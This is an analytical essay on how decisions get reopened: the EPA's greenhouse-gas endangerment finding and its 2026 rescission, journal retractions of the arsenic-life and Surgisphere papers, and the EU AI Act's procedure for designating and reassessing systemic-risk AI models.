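In 1999, 19 organisations asked the EPA to regulate greenhouse gases from vehicles. The agency refused in 2003, mainly because it read the Clean Air Act as not covering climate change. In Massachusetts v. EPA (2007), the US Supreme Court rejected that reading by five votes to four. After the ruling, the agency could avoid acting only if it determined that greenhouse gases do not contribute to climate change, or if it gave a reasonable explanation for not deciding whether they do. Scientific uncertainty would justify not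 deciding only if it was too "profound" for a reasoned judgment.

The Administrator signed the finding on 7 December 2009, after more than 380,000 public comments. According to EPA (2010), she found that six greenhouse gases together may reasonably be anticipated to endanger current and future generations, and that new vehicles contribute to the problem. Vehicles accounted for 4.3% of the world's annual emissions. EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), the rule that later withdrew the finding, reports that she acknowledged the agency would usually expect a larger share in a local pollution problem. The first vehicle standards followed in 2010.

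The phrase "may reasonably be anticipated" does not require certainty, so casting doubt on one prediction is not enough to show that the finding was wrong.

### The test for petitioners

Anyone who objects to a proposed rule must normally do so during the public comment period. Section 307(d)(7)(B) of the act requires the agency to reconsider a rule in response to a later objection that meets two conditions. First, it must have been impracticable to raise the objection during the comment period, or the grounds for it must have arisen afterwards but before the deadline for going to court, which is 60 days after publication. Second, the objection must be "of central relevance to the outcome of the rule". The reconsideration proceeding must offer the same rights of comment as the original one. If the agency refuses to reconsider, the petitioner can ask a court to review the refusal. The rule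 stays in force throughout, although the agency or a court may suspend it for up to three months.

The first condition combines a diligence test with a very short limit on when new grounds may arise. The finding appeared in the Federal Register on 15 December 2009, so that limit expired in mid-February 2010. A study published in March would not have obliged the agency to act, however strong it was. Petitioners could still have asked for a new rule, but the Supreme Court has called judicial review of refusals to make rules "extremely limited".

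The second condition is a decisiveness test, and its strictness depends on what "central relevance" means. The EPA reads it as requiring "substantial support for the argument that the regulation should be revised". It pointed out that another part of the act uses a looser phrase, "central relevance to the rulemaking", for late documents that the agency only has to put on file, whereas an objection that forces it to reconsider a finished rule has to bear on the outcome.

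The Pacific Legal Foundation, one of the petitioners, argued for a milder test, under which the agency must reconsider whenever new information casts "substantial uncertainty" over a rule, even if nobody has shown that the information is true. The agency replied that the 1982 case behind this argument, Kennecott, concerned inadequate public notice. The agency's reading fits the wording better, and the foundation's would make almost any finding about the future easy to reopen. But the agency's reading has the same drawback that Geiß saw in the ICJ's first stage, because a petitioner who has to show substantial support for changing the rule must argue most of the case before the proceeding begins.

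### Leaked emails and two mistakes

In November 2009, after the comment period had closed, someone leaked emails from the Climatic Research Unit, a British research group that maintains one of the main records of global temperature. Nine of the ten petitions challenged the science, citing the emails, a handful of new studies, and mistakes in the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The tenth was about the effect on factories and power plants and the overlap with fuel economy rules.

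Nobody could have raised the emails during the comment period, so the dispute over them was about relevance. The agency listed six conclusions that supported the finding:

- human emissions are raising greenhouse gas levels;
- the gases warm the climate;
- the climate is changing unusually fast;
- emissions are the main cause of recent warming;
- greenhouse gas levels will keep rising;
- the risks to health and welfare will grow.

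The EPA then considered whether the petitioners' material changed any of these conclusions or reduced confidence in them. It published about 360 pages of responses with its denial in July 2010.

The agency found that the petitioners had often quoted the emails out of context. It also relied on inquiries by a House of Commons committee, Pennsylvania State University and two panels for the University of East Anglia, where the research group was based. None found scientific misconduct or deliberate data manipulation, although the agency accepted a recommendation for more openness about the underlying data.

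The agency confirmed two errors in the IPCC's report of almost 3,000 pages, one about how soon the Himalayan glaciers might melt and the other about how much of the Netherlands lies below sea level. Neither figure had played a part in the finding, so correcting them did not change any of the six conclusions. The agency said that it had already considered many of the points raised in the studies, and that the petitioners had misread some of the studies and overlooked other new research.

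Like the boundary between Tunisia and Libya, the endangerment finding rested on many factors weighed together, including air and ocean temperatures, sea level and Arctic ice. A petitioner therefore had to say which of them an error affected and by how much. The agency thought the petitions' main defect was that they didn't do this and instead assumed that mistakes in one place made everything else unreliable.

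A better version of the petitioners' argument is that a mistake that gets past reviewers is some evidence of careless reviewing, and careless reviewers may have missed other mistakes that do matter. Two errors are weak evidence of carelessness, given how hard the IPCC's opponents had been looking. But the agency overreached somewhat when it took the small number as proof that the review procedures were "highly effective", since the petitioners had not audited the report page by page.

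The agency could also use late evidence more freely than the petitioners could. It relied heavily on an assessment that the US National Research Council published in May 2010, three months after the period for raising new grounds had ended. A petitioner with a report from the same month challenging the finding could not have used it to force a proceeding.

In 2012 the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld both the finding and the denial of the petitions in Coalition for Responsible Regulation v. EPA. It agreed that the agency was right to leave policy consequences out of a scientific judgment. It also applied a version of the central-relevance test to a procedural complaint that the agency had not sent the finding to its Science Advisory Board, and saw no substantial likelihood that doing so would have significantly changed the result. When the full court declined to rehear the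 case, Judge Brown dissented, arguing that Congress had written the act to deal with poisoned air and its local effects. The agency adopted much the same argument 14 years later.

### The petitions of 2017 and after

Opponents petitioned again starting in 2017, when Donald Trump became president. EPA's *Endangerment and Cause or Contribute Findings for Greenhouse Gases* (2022) lists four petitions, from a group of electricity consumers, two policy institutes and the FAIR Energy Foundation. One of the institutes represented a packing company, an oil company and other businesses. The agency denied the petitions in January 2021, in the last days of Trump's first term, and denied them again in April 2022 under President Biden.

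These petitions came far too late for mandatory reconsideration, so in 2022 the agency treated them as ordinary requests for a new rule and answered them on the merits. It accepted that several recent studies contradicted the large scientific assessments but gave the assessments more weight. That is usually sensible, because an assessment weighs many studies against one another. But a sound new result may then have little effect until the next assessment includes it, which can be years later.

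### Withdrawing the finding by rulemaking

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump ordered the Administrator to report on whether the finding was lawful and still applicable. The agency published a proposal to rescind it on 1 August 2025, arguing mainly that the act did not authorise the finding. It also proposed, as a scientific alternative, that the Administrator make a new finding that the record did not support the 2009 conclusions, partly because later data showed that many of the predictions had been "overly pessimistic". For the scientific argument, the agency drew on a draft report by the Climate Working Group, a small group of scientists at the Department of Energy.

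The EPA received about 572,000 comments, and the scientific alternative drew the largest share. The National Academies submitted a new report in response to that alternative, and the agency then dropped it. In the final rule, published on 18 February 2026, the agency wrote that the Administrator still had concerns about the science but that section 202(a) gave it no authority to resolve them. It said it was not relying on the Climate Working Group at all. It also rescinded the petition denials of 2010 and 2022 because, it said, they had decided scientific questions unnecessarily.

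The EPA gave several legal grounds and said that each was enough by itself. It now reads "air pollution" in section 202(a) as pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure, which excludes harm from climate change. It also concluded that an Administrator cannot make an endangerment finding separately from the standards that follow, as the agency did in 2009. It invoked the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great economic and political importance. In 2022, the Supreme Court used that doctrine against the agency's climate rules for power plants.

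The agency's last ground was futility, and for this one it did use climate models. It calculated that ending all greenhouse gas emissions from vehicles in the United States would lower the global temperature in 2100 by about 0.037°C and the sea level by 1.4 centimetres. It called these effects trivial, noting that measured global temperature had varied by 0.14°C between 2016 and 2025.

Comparing a small permanent rise with natural variation is a weak argument. Variation makes the rise harder to detect, but the rise still does harm on top of it. The argument would also excuse almost any single source, since climate change is the sum of many small contributions. In a 2021 case about power plants, the D.C. Circuit said that if they did not contribute significantly, it would be "nigh impossible" for any source to do so. The Supreme Court later reversed that decision on another issue. The EPA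 replies that Congress wrote section 202(a) for problems that American vehicle standards can reduce.

Kranz, Jenks and Dewey (2026), in *Eliminating the Foundation*, object that the agency dropped its scientific case but still relies on a scientific conclusion, that vehicle emissions are too small to matter. They also point out that it made similar legal arguments in 2003 and lost. The Supreme Court held in 2007 that the text of the act "forecloses" the agency's reading, and wrote that American vehicles make a "meaningful contribution" to greenhouse gas concentrations. The agency answers that the court was interpreting the general definition of "air pollutant", not the words "air pollution" in section 202(a). That distinction is narrow, because the case concerned section 202(a). The D.C. Circuit cannot overrule the 2007 decision, so the agency's best chance is probably in the Supreme Court.

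### The challengers become the petitioners

Health and environmental groups challenged the rescission in the D.C. Circuit on the day of publication. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program also lists challenges by eighteen young people and a trade association for electric transport. The rescission took effect on 20 April 2026 and removed the vehicle standards while the case was pending.

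Opponents of the rescission have also filed four petitions for reconsideration with the agency, according to the Climate Litigation Database. E&E News' *Endangerment finding takes effect, spotlight shifts to courts* reports their complaint that the final rule relied on modelling the public had never seen. If so, they could not have objected to it in time and should easily meet the first condition of section 307. The second condition is harder to meet because the agency can answer that futility was only one of several sufficient grounds, so even a serious flaw in the models would not change the outcome. The ICJ rejected El Salvador's request for revision for a similar reason. The petitioners' best reply is that the agency also used the futility calculation to support its reading of the statute.

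The court case has moved slowly. Menton's *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* (2026), a blog post by an opponent of the finding, quotes a 22 April order that postponed briefing proposals until the judges had dealt with preliminary motions, including requests to suspend the rescission and to complete the agency's record. On 29 July most of the challengers asked for a 30-day pause because of the new futility analysis. By mid-August the motions were still undecided and the court had set no schedule for arguments on the merits, according to *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), a post on Watts Up With That?, a website that opposes climate regulation.

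### Should the agency be free to do this?

Some commenters told the EPA that it could rescind the finding only through section 307 or in extraordinary circumstances such as mistake or fraud. That is close to the power Owen Roberts claimed for the Mixed Claims Commission. The agency replied that section 307 applies to petitioners and not to "an EPA-initiated reconsideration". An agency may normally reverse itself if it admits the change, explains it reasonably and considers the people who relied on the old position. The test in section 307 therefore determines who can force the agency to begin a proceeding, but doesn't limit the agency's power to reconsider a finding itself.

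There are good reasons why section 307 does not bind the agency. If it did, the EPA could not correct a mistake that came to light a year after a rule, or tighten a standard when the evidence of harm grew stronger. The agency must also do more work to rescind a finding than to defend it. It denied the petitions in 2010 and 2022 without seeking public comment, whereas the rescission required a published proposal, hearings and answers to comments. Finally, an agency that sincerely concludes it never had a power can hardly keep using it.

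The agency added that voters had chosen a new policy in the 2024 election, which it called an "independent and sufficient basis" for revising its legal interpretations. An election result gives an agency some reason to change policy or reconsider a legal reading, but no reason to change a finding of fact, since the effect of carbon dioxide on the climate does not depend on who wins. The agency did not claim otherwise, but its revision removed the finding of fact along with the legal interpretation.

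The EPA's choice to rescind the finding on legal grounds is also a problem. The proposal invited comments on the evidence, and most commenters addressed it, but the final rule left those arguments unresolved. A new scientific finding would have exposed the agency's reasoning about the climate to judicial review, and a later Administrator could have reversed it on better evidence. If the courts accept that section 202(a) does not cover climate change, no later Administrator can restore the finding, however strong the evidence becomes, unless Congress changes the law.

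People had relied on the finding for 16 years. Carmakers that did better than the standards required had earned credits, which they could sell to companies that fell short. The agency stopped recognising all credit balances on the day the rescission took effect, so companies with credits lost them and companies in deficit owed nothing. It said it had no discretion to phase out the programme because it could not keep an unlawful rule in force to protect those who had relied on it. It also refused a request from some truck manufacturers to repeal the strictest new standards separately, so that they would know which standards applied if a court blocked the larger rescission.

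Congress can take this freedom away. In NRDC v. Regan (2023), which some of the commenters cited, the D.C. Circuit held that the EPA could not withdraw a decision to regulate a contaminant in drinking water, because the statute provided that the agency "shall" propose a standard within 24 months of deciding to regulate. Section 202(a) has no such deadline for greenhouse gases. A provision like the one for drinking water stops a new administration from dropping a finding it dislikes, but it also stops an agency from withdrawing a finding it has discovered to be mistaken.

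## Scientific retraction: the arsenic-life and Surgisphere papers

The EPA withdrew its endangerment finding without deciding whether the science behind it was sound, whereas journals usually withdraw a paper because they no longer trust it. A *retraction* is a public notice in which a journal tells readers not to rely on a paper, which normally stays online with a label. Many journals consult guidance from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), a membership body for editors and publishers. This guidance is much looser than the rules of courts and agencies. *Science* took more than fourteen years to retract a paper about bacteria that supposedly lived on arsenic, while *The Lancet* took thirteen days to retract a Covid-19 drug study that had led the World Health Organization (WHO) to halt part of a worldwide trial.

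### What COPE tells editors

The third version of COPE's *Retraction guidelines*, published on 4 September 2025, describes retraction as a way to correct the literature and alert readers to papers so badly flawed that "their findings and conclusions cannot be relied upon". The flaw may come from honest error, a naive mistake or misconduct. The purpose of retraction is "not to punish the authors".

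The main ground for retracting a paper is clear evidence that its findings are unreliable. Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines* also lists grounds that concern how the paper was produced, such as plagiarism, unethical research, rigged peer review and undisclosed conflicts of interest. An editor can retract a paper on these grounds even if its results are correct. The 2025 version of the guidelines covers paper mills, businesses that produce fake papers and sell the authorship, in more detail than the old one. An editor can also retract a review of many studies if the review's conclusions depend on work that a journal has since corrected or retracted, so one retraction can lead to others.

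Editors can also publish two notices that are milder than a retraction. Suppose a trial reports that a tablet lowers blood pressure by ten points, and one table misprints the patients' average age. The conclusion is unaffected, so the journal publishes a *correction*. Then a reader notices that two hospitals sent in identical figures for forty patients, and the authors need several months to find the original records. The journal publishes an *expression of concern* to warn readers while the editor investigates. If the records show that a pharmacist swapped the tablets and the placebos, the journal should retract the paper, even though nobody was dishonest.

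The choice between correcting and retracting a paper works as a decisiveness test because it depends on whether the conclusions hold despite the error. An expression of concern needs less evidence than either. According to *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, published by the news site Retraction Watch, the doubts must be "substantial and credible enough to warrant alerting readers". The editor may later decide that the paper needs no change, correct it, retract it, or report that nobody could resolve the doubts, in which case the notice can stay up permanently. The ICJ has no intermediate measure like the expression of concern.

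Anyone can raise a concern about a paper, and COPE now suggests naming that person in the retraction notice if they agree. The editor decides whether to retract. Publishers may investigate and make recommendations, but COPE wants to keep business interests out of the decision. Someone else takes over only if the editor is compromised or has a conflict of interest. In a weaker sense, every editor has a conflict, because retracting a paper means admitting that the journal's own checks failed.

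### Deadlines for the editor and none for the critic

COPE advises journals to publish a retraction notice as soon as the editor is confident that the paper is seriously flawed. It lists reasons that should not delay the notice, including uncooperative authors and an unfinished university investigation. If settling the matter will take several months, the journal should publish an expression of concern in the meantime.

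COPE sets no deadlines for any of this. Its chair, Nancy Chescheir, told Retraction Watch that the time an editor needs varies too much from case to case. Andrew Grey, a University of Auckland researcher whose complaints have led to many retractions, called the advice too vague. He thought journals should publish a retraction notice within a few weeks of deciding to retract, and said that it can take many months. The US National Academies' *Corrections and Retractions*, which presents their recent report, gives targets. Editors should assess a concern within 4 weeks. By 12 weeks they should have published a final or interim notice or be deciding what to do, and by 25 weeks they should have resolved most cases.

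These targets apply to whoever makes the decision, unlike the time limits in Article 61 and section 307, which apply to the party asking for it. COPE sets no such limit and no diligence test, so a reader can report a fault ten years after publication, even if anyone could have seen it on the first day.

The usual reasons for finality are weaker for scientific papers. The winner of a lawsuit relies on the judgment staying in place, whether or not it was right, but a doctor who prescribes a drug because of a paper relies on the paper being true and is better off learning that it is false, however late. A diligence test mainly protects an opponent from having to argue the same case twice. A paper has no such opponent, though its authors may have built careers on it.

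### Arsenic life

On 2 December 2010, Felisa Wolfe-Simon and eleven colleagues published a report online in *Science* about GFAJ-1, a bacterium from California's salty, alkaline Mono Lake. Phosphorus forms part of the backbone of DNA, and every known organism needs it. According to the report, GFAJ-1 could grow when short of phosphorus by using arsenic in its place, and could even build arsenic into its DNA. NASA, which had helped fund the work, announced it at a press conference.

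Other scientists objected almost at once, and two of their objections concerned contamination. The arsenic compound the researchers fed to the bacteria may have contained traces of phosphate, so the bacteria could have grown without using the arsenic. The researchers also may not have cleaned the DNA properly before measuring it, so the arsenic they detected may have been merely stuck to the sample.

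*Science* held back the print version until 3 June 2011, when it ran the paper with eight critical comments and a reply from the authors. In July 2012 it published two studies, one from Rosemary Redfield's laboratory at the University of British Columbia and one from ETH Zurich. According to Science News' *Arsenic-based life gets even more toxic*, the studies found that GFAJ-1 tolerates arsenic extremely well and is very good at scavenging phosphorus, but found no sign that it lives on arsenic.

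The journal still left the paper in place. In 2012 it retracted papers only to warn readers of manipulated data or when authors reported a problem themselves, and its editors saw no fraud. Like the Mixed Claims Commission, it treated dishonesty, but not new evidence, as a ground for reopening.

According to Retraction Watch's *After 15 years of controversy, Science retracts ‘arsenic life’ paper* (2025), the matter had come up again by October 2024, after a *New York Times* reporter writing about Wolfe-Simon contacted the journal. The editors and authors began negotiating the wording of a notice in January 2025, with COPE as mediator. They did not agree, and *Science* retracted the paper on 24 July 2025.

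### A new standard and an old file

The biologist Jerry Coyne reproduced the retraction notice and the authors' reply in *Science finally retracts the 2010 “arsenic life” paper* (2025), a post on his blog, Why Evolution Is True. Holden Thorp, *Science*'s editor-in-chief, wrote in the notice that the journal's standards for retraction "have expanded". The editors now consider it appropriate to retract a paper whose "reported experiments do not support its key conclusions", even without fraud. Thorp based the decision on the 2011 comments and the 2012 studies.

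The editors therefore had no evidence in 2025 that they had lacked in 2012. The 2012 studies would have counted as new evidence when they appeared, but by 2025 only the journal's policy had changed. Thorp also mentioned continuing media inquiries, which he took as a sign that the paper was still part of scientific discussion. The journal seems to have acted when it did because of a newspaper story.

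All eleven surviving authors disagreed with the retraction, and ten signed a letter. They accepted that they could have written the paper more carefully but stood by their data. "No misconduct or error is alleged", they wrote. In their view, disputes about how well the evidence supports a conclusion are a normal part of science, for other scientists to settle. They argued that *Science* had gone beyond COPE's guidelines, which they read as requiring clear evidence of major error, fabrication or falsification. Thorp and the executive editor, Valda Vinson, answered in a blog post that COPE had for some time allowed editors to retract for honest error.

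The COPE guidelines in force that July, which were replaced six weeks later, told editors to consider retraction if they had clear evidence that findings were unreliable because of major error or misconduct. The editors were right that they did not have to show misconduct, but they did have to show an error, as the authors argued. The retraction notice didn't describe one, but Thorp and Vinson did in the blog post, where they wrote that the results came from contamination and that the key conclusion rested on "flawed data".

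Ariel Anbar, one of the authors, told Retraction Watch that the journal had never included this point in a draft of the notice, and that the authors saw the blog post only when a reporter sent it to them. He said that the editors had first relied on the 2012 studies, and that after the authors listed ways in which those studies differed from their own conditions, they heard nothing for months and then received a new draft about expanded standards. Thorp said that contamination was more detail than a notice usually contains, and that the point was not new.

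The reason in the blog post is the better one. If the DNA was contaminated, the experiment was faulty, because its measurements did not show arsenic inside the DNA. The standard in the notice is much broader and covers any paper whose conclusions go beyond what its data can support. Coyne gives the example of Sewall Wright's "shifting balance" theory of evolution, which reached the textbooks even though Coyne thinks the evidence never supported it. Few people would want journals to retract every paper of that kind, and Thorp has no plans to review even those that *Science* published with technical comments.

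He acts on a complaint only if it is detailed and technical, and only if the journal can examine data without help from the authors or their institution. That is a reasonable way to limit the work, but it also means that a paper's fate depends partly on whether someone has taken the trouble to complain.

The authors had a fair procedural complaint, much like El Salvador's, because the journal published its best reason for retracting without showing it to them first. The harm was smaller here, since they had already answered the contamination argument in 2011 and could repeat that answer. Seeing the reason beforehand probably wouldn't have changed the outcome either. Bruce Alberts, who was editor-in-chief when the criticisms first appeared, asked why the authors had not used the intervening years to carry out "the obvious experiments". If GFAJ-1 builds arsenic into its DNA, a more carefully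 cleaned sample should still contain arsenic.

### Thirteen days in 2020

The Surgisphere study appeared in *The Lancet* on 22 May 2020. It reported that hospital patients with Covid-19 who received the malaria drugs hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine died more often and had more heart problems than those who did not. The patient records came from Surgisphere, a company whose founder, Sapan Desai, was one of the study's four authors.

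WHO was already testing hydroxychloroquine in its Solidarity trial, which randomly assigned hospital patients to one of several drugs or to usual care alone. The day after the *Lancet* study came out, the trial's Executive Group, which represented ten of the participating countries, decided to temporarily pause the hydroxychloroquine arm. WHO's *Rolling updates on coronavirus disease (COVID-19)* (2020) describes the pause as a precaution while the trial's safety committee reviewed the data. WHO's director-general announced the pause on 25 May and linked it to the study, according to an Associated Press report in KFF Health News' *WHO Temporarily Halts Anti-Malarial Drug Trial For Safety Review*.

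Other researchers soon doubted the data, and CIDRAP's *Controversy over data in hydroxychloroquine COVID-19 study grows* reported that the authors had refused to give information about the hospitals involved. On 2 June *The Lancet* published an expression of concern citing "serious scientific questions" about the study. The notice added that the authors outside Surgisphere had commissioned an independent audit and expected results very soon.

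The auditors withdrew because Surgisphere, citing confidentiality, would not give them the full dataset or its client contracts. Mehra, Ruschitzka and Patel (2020) wrote in *Retraction—Hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine with or without a macrolide for treatment of COVID-19* that they could "no longer vouch for the veracity of the primary data sources". Desai did not sign the notice. *The Lancet* retracted the study on 4 June, in a notice dated the next day. The *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted an earlier Surgisphere study about an hour later, according to MORU (2020), an Oxford University tropical medicine unit that was running its own hydroxychloroquine trial.

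The journal retracted the paper because nobody could check the records, though nobody had yet proved them false. Tunisia had to prove its case to reopen a judgment, whereas the *Lancet* authors lost their paper because they could not prove theirs when challenged. Under COPE's present advice, missing information alone would normally lead to an expression of concern. Retraction was easier to justify here because three of the four authors asked for it. It also prevented Surgisphere from keeping the study in the literature by withholding the data.

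### The trial restarted on its own data

WHO lifted the pause on 3 June, eleven days after the Executive Group had decided on it and the day before the retraction. The safety committee had reviewed the deaths recorded in the trial and saw no reason to change the trial, and the Executive Group accepted its advice. The expression of concern may have made it easier to restart, but WHO cited the trial's mortality data as the reason. The committee did not have to decide whether the *Lancet* study was honest, accurate or likely to be retracted.

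The trial's data would also have been better evidence than the study even if every Surgisphere record had been genuine. In ordinary hospital care, doctors choose who receives a drug, and they may give an unproven one to the sickest patients, who are more likely to die anyway. Statistical adjustment can only partly correct for that. Solidarity assigned the drug at random, so a large difference in deaths would have been hard to explain except as an effect of the drug. The early numbers were presumably too small to rule out a modest harm, which is why the committee kept monitoring.

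The halt to MORU's own trial, COPCOV, had no such exit. The trial tested whether lower doses of the two drugs could prevent illness. After the *Lancet* study, the British medicines regulator suggested that the unit stop enrolling people, and the unit promptly sent the regulator the scientific evidence. About two weeks later, on the day after the retraction, the unit still had no permission to restart. *COVID-19 therapeutics* reports that France's regulator had also suspended recruitment to hydroxychloroquine trials. The retraction removed the reason for these halts, but only the regulators could lift them.

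MORU recommended that regulators check that published data are genuine and relevant before acting on them. That would have avoided the pause, but Surgisphere refused its data even to auditors its own co-authors had commissioned, so a regulator without legal powers over the company might have waited weeks and learned nothing. If the drug had been killing patients, they would have kept receiving it in the meantime. WHO's approach seems better when the suspected harm is death. It paused on weak evidence and immediately asked a committee to review stronger evidence, which worked because the trial already had a committee and relevant data. MORU's other recommendation, that journals refuse papers based on data nobody can inspect, would have prevented the problem with far fewer drawbacks.

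On 17 June WHO announced the end of the hydroxychloroquine arm for a different reason. Results from Solidarity, the British Recovery trial and a review of other evidence showed that the drug did not reduce deaths among hospital patients. Investigators stopped assigning patients to hydroxychloroquine, but those already taking it could finish their course. On 4 July WHO accepted a formal recommendation to discontinue the arm, as *Public health round-up* records. *Remdesivir in treating hospitalized patients with COVID-19* reports interim death rates of 10.2% on hydroxychloroquine and 8.9% in the comparison group, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

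The retraction removed one reason for thinking the drug dangerous, but it was not evidence that the drug was safe or effective. Those questions were left to the trials. Anyone who had taken the retraction as support for the drug would have had to change their mind within two weeks.

### How long retractions usually take

Both papers are extreme cases in how long they took to be retracted. *Can news and social media attention reduce the influence of problematic research?* (2025) covers 15,461 retracted articles published between 2012 and 2021. Journals took 918 days on average (about two and a half years) to retract them, and the slowest retraction took 4,335 days (almost twelve years). *Science* took about 5,350 days to retract the arsenic-life paper.

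The delays are more uneven than the average suggests. *Citations After Retraction* (2025), a preliminary analysis, also found a mean of 2.5 years but a median of only one year, so a minority of very late retractions must raise the mean. *Retractions in Rheumatology* found a median of 18 months, with 18% taking more than five years. NZ Doctor's *Killing the 'zombie papers'* describes a study of 25,480 retracted articles from a century of publishing, which found an average of nearly three years.

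All these figures probably understate the problem, because they include only papers that a journal has retracted. A journal may still retract a bad paper from 2015, but the figures leave it out until then. The figures for recent years are the most misleading, because the set of 15,461 articles includes retractions only up to 2024. A paper published in 2021 could enter it only if its journal retracted it within about three years.

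The evidence conflicts on whether journals are slower to retract papers for honest error than for misconduct. *Analysis of Retractions in Nursing from Publications Between 2000 and 2024* found that retraction took an average of 2.33 years for honest errors and 1.42 years for misconduct, but mass retractions in 2023, many of papers only a year old, lowered the misconduct average. In rheumatology, retraction took a median of 13 months for data errors and 18 months for misconduct. The two sets of figures use different categories and different averages, so neither result is strong evidence about journals in general.

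### Whether readers notice

A retraction helps only if readers learn of it, and most citations of retracted papers suggest that they haven't. *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (2026) cites a 2021 study of biomedical articles in which only 5.4% of passages citing a paper after its retraction mentioned the retraction. In another study, of one fraudulent clinical trial, 96% of later citations failed to mention the retraction. Some of the citing researchers may have known and had a good reason to cite the paper, such as a method that was still sound, but this is unlikely to explain so many omissions.

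*Citations After Retraction* found that 56% of citations to retracted papers came after the retraction. Most papers collect few citations in their first year, and half of the retractions in that dataset came within about a year, so most citations would come after the retraction even if retraction reduced them considerably.

Whether retraction reduces citations seems to depend on the paper. *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?* (2025) compared retracted papers with similar unretracted ones. Papers with more citations before retraction lost more afterward, both in number and in proportion. Highly cited papers were also more likely to attract public attention when retracted, which may be how their readers learned of the retraction.

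The outcome is worse for papers that attract less attention. Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don’t change citation rates, new study finds* describes what happened to 172 papers that researchers flagged to journals in 2019. When editors issued notices, they did so an average of five years after publication. Citations rose and fell in much the same way whether or not a paper had received a notice, peaking 45 to 65 months after publication. The delay may explain a good part of this result, because the average notice appeared when citations were already at their peak and most of the paper's influence had already occurred. The speed of a notice therefore probably matters more than its severity.

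### Does retraction punish honest error?

Scientists have reason to see a retraction as a punishment, although COPE and the publishers insist it isn't one. Greg Mayer, a biologist who commented on Coyne's post, compared the label to a scarlet letter. The publisher MDPI sorted the retractions of 2025 by cause in *Learning from Retractions to Drive Prevention Strategies*. Rigged peer review and paper mills accounted for 43%, citation manipulation for 23%, and manipulated images or data for 15%. Since about four in five retractions involved some kind of manipulation, a reader who doesn't know the scientist will reasonably suspect cheating when a paper is marked as retracted.

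If retraction works as a punishment, honest scientists will resist it and may hide mistakes they would otherwise report. The arsenic-life team fought the notice for months, although the editors were not accusing them of misconduct. Wolfe-Simon had left science long before, after intense criticism online, so the retraction did not cause the worst of the damage to her, though it revived the story.

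Coyne wants journals to reserve retraction for fraud and misconduct, and to attach a disclaimer to honest papers that turn out to be wrong. Martyn Poliakoff, a chemist at the University of Nottingham, similarly asked whether a "health warning" might have been enough, according to Horizons' *Dispute about retracting an article* (2026). Either label would keep the data available and spare the authors the stigma of retraction. But *Science* has kept the retracted paper available too, with a link in the notice. And readers already overlook retractions, the strongest label journals have, so they would probably overlook a milder one more often.

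The more serious problem with Coyne's proposal is that a journal would have to establish fault before it could properly warn readers. Universities investigate misconduct slowly, and editors cannot easily tell a careless scientist from a dishonest one. *Science* followed roughly this policy in 2012, and a paper contradicted by other work in the journal stayed unmarked for thirteen years. The National Academies recommend that editors judge a paper's reliability separately from any inquiry into intent or blame. David Sanders, a Purdue University biologist who had long called for the retraction, argues in *The 'arsenic life' paper's retraction is good* (2025) that retracting a paper without misconduct sets no dangerous precedent. Redfield argued in a comment on Coyne's post that, without a retraction, a newcomer to the field might believe the result.

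The editors' argument is stronger when an experiment has failed, as this one did if the DNA was contaminated, and the authors' argument is stronger when scientists agree about the data but disagree about what they mean. Anbar insisted that the arsenic-life dispute was about interpretation, and his claim was easier to believe because the notice named no error.

Vague retraction notices do the most harm to honest authors. Chescheir complained to Retraction Watch that some say little more than that the journal has retracted the paper, and MDPI's *Learning from Retractions to Drive Prevention Strategies* attributes part of the vagueness to publishers' fear of legal claims. When a publisher avoids saying plainly that a scientist cheated, the notice could equally describe one who mixed up two samples, and readers who can't tell the difference will assume that both cheated.

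## The EU AI Act: reassessing a systemic-risk designation

Under the *EU AI Act* (2024), the European Commission, the EU's executive, can designate an AI model as posing systemic risk. The company that provides the model must then wait six months before asking for a reassessment, and its request must give reasons that "have arisen since" the decision. That wording may exclude the discovery that a test was faulty from the start.

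A designation adds duties but does not halt a model. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the company must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. A free open-source model also loses its exemptions from some paperwork, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In urgent cases, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) also lets the Commission keep a model off the market if it sees evidence of a breach and a risk of serious damage. A company designated by mistake could therefore be penalized for breaching duties that should not have applied to it.

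### Two routes into the category

The Act covers *general-purpose AI models*, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks, as large language models can. It singles out models with *systemic risk*, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, for example to public health or security, that is specific to the most capable models. Article 51 gives two ways for a model to enter this category.

A general-purpose AI model can qualify as a systemic-risk model under the EU AI Act by having "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Commission calls training compute an imperfect proxy for capabilities in its guidelines, but a company can estimate it before training begins. The extra duties for systemic-risk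 models apply as soon as a model meets the condition, without an official decision.

Under the Act, a model's *provider*, the company that develops it and puts it on the market, must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Companies plan their computing in advance, so the notification may be due before training starts.

The Commission can also designate a model, on its own initiative or after a formal alert from the Act's scientific panel, if it decides that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact. Annex XIII lists the criteria it should consider, including the model's size, training data and compute, input and output types, benchmark results, and number of business and other users. Designation can therefore cover a model that was trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations but performs as well as leading models, or one that matters because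 so many people use it.

The Commission can also designate a model that crossed the threshold if its provider failed to notify the Commission. The duties then run from the day the model met the condition, rather than from the day the Commission informs the provider, as in an ordinary designation.

### Rebutting the presumption

When a provider notifies the Commission, it may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the guidelines require arguments "manifestly calling into question" the presumption of systemic risk. It can submit benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model is unfinished. The Commission compares the model with the most advanced models at the time of notification and considers how far its training compute exceeds the threshold.

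Safeguards do not help a company at this stage. In the Commission's view, a model with a filter that blocks dangerous answers still poses systemic risks, and the filter is a way of managing them, which the extra duties already require.

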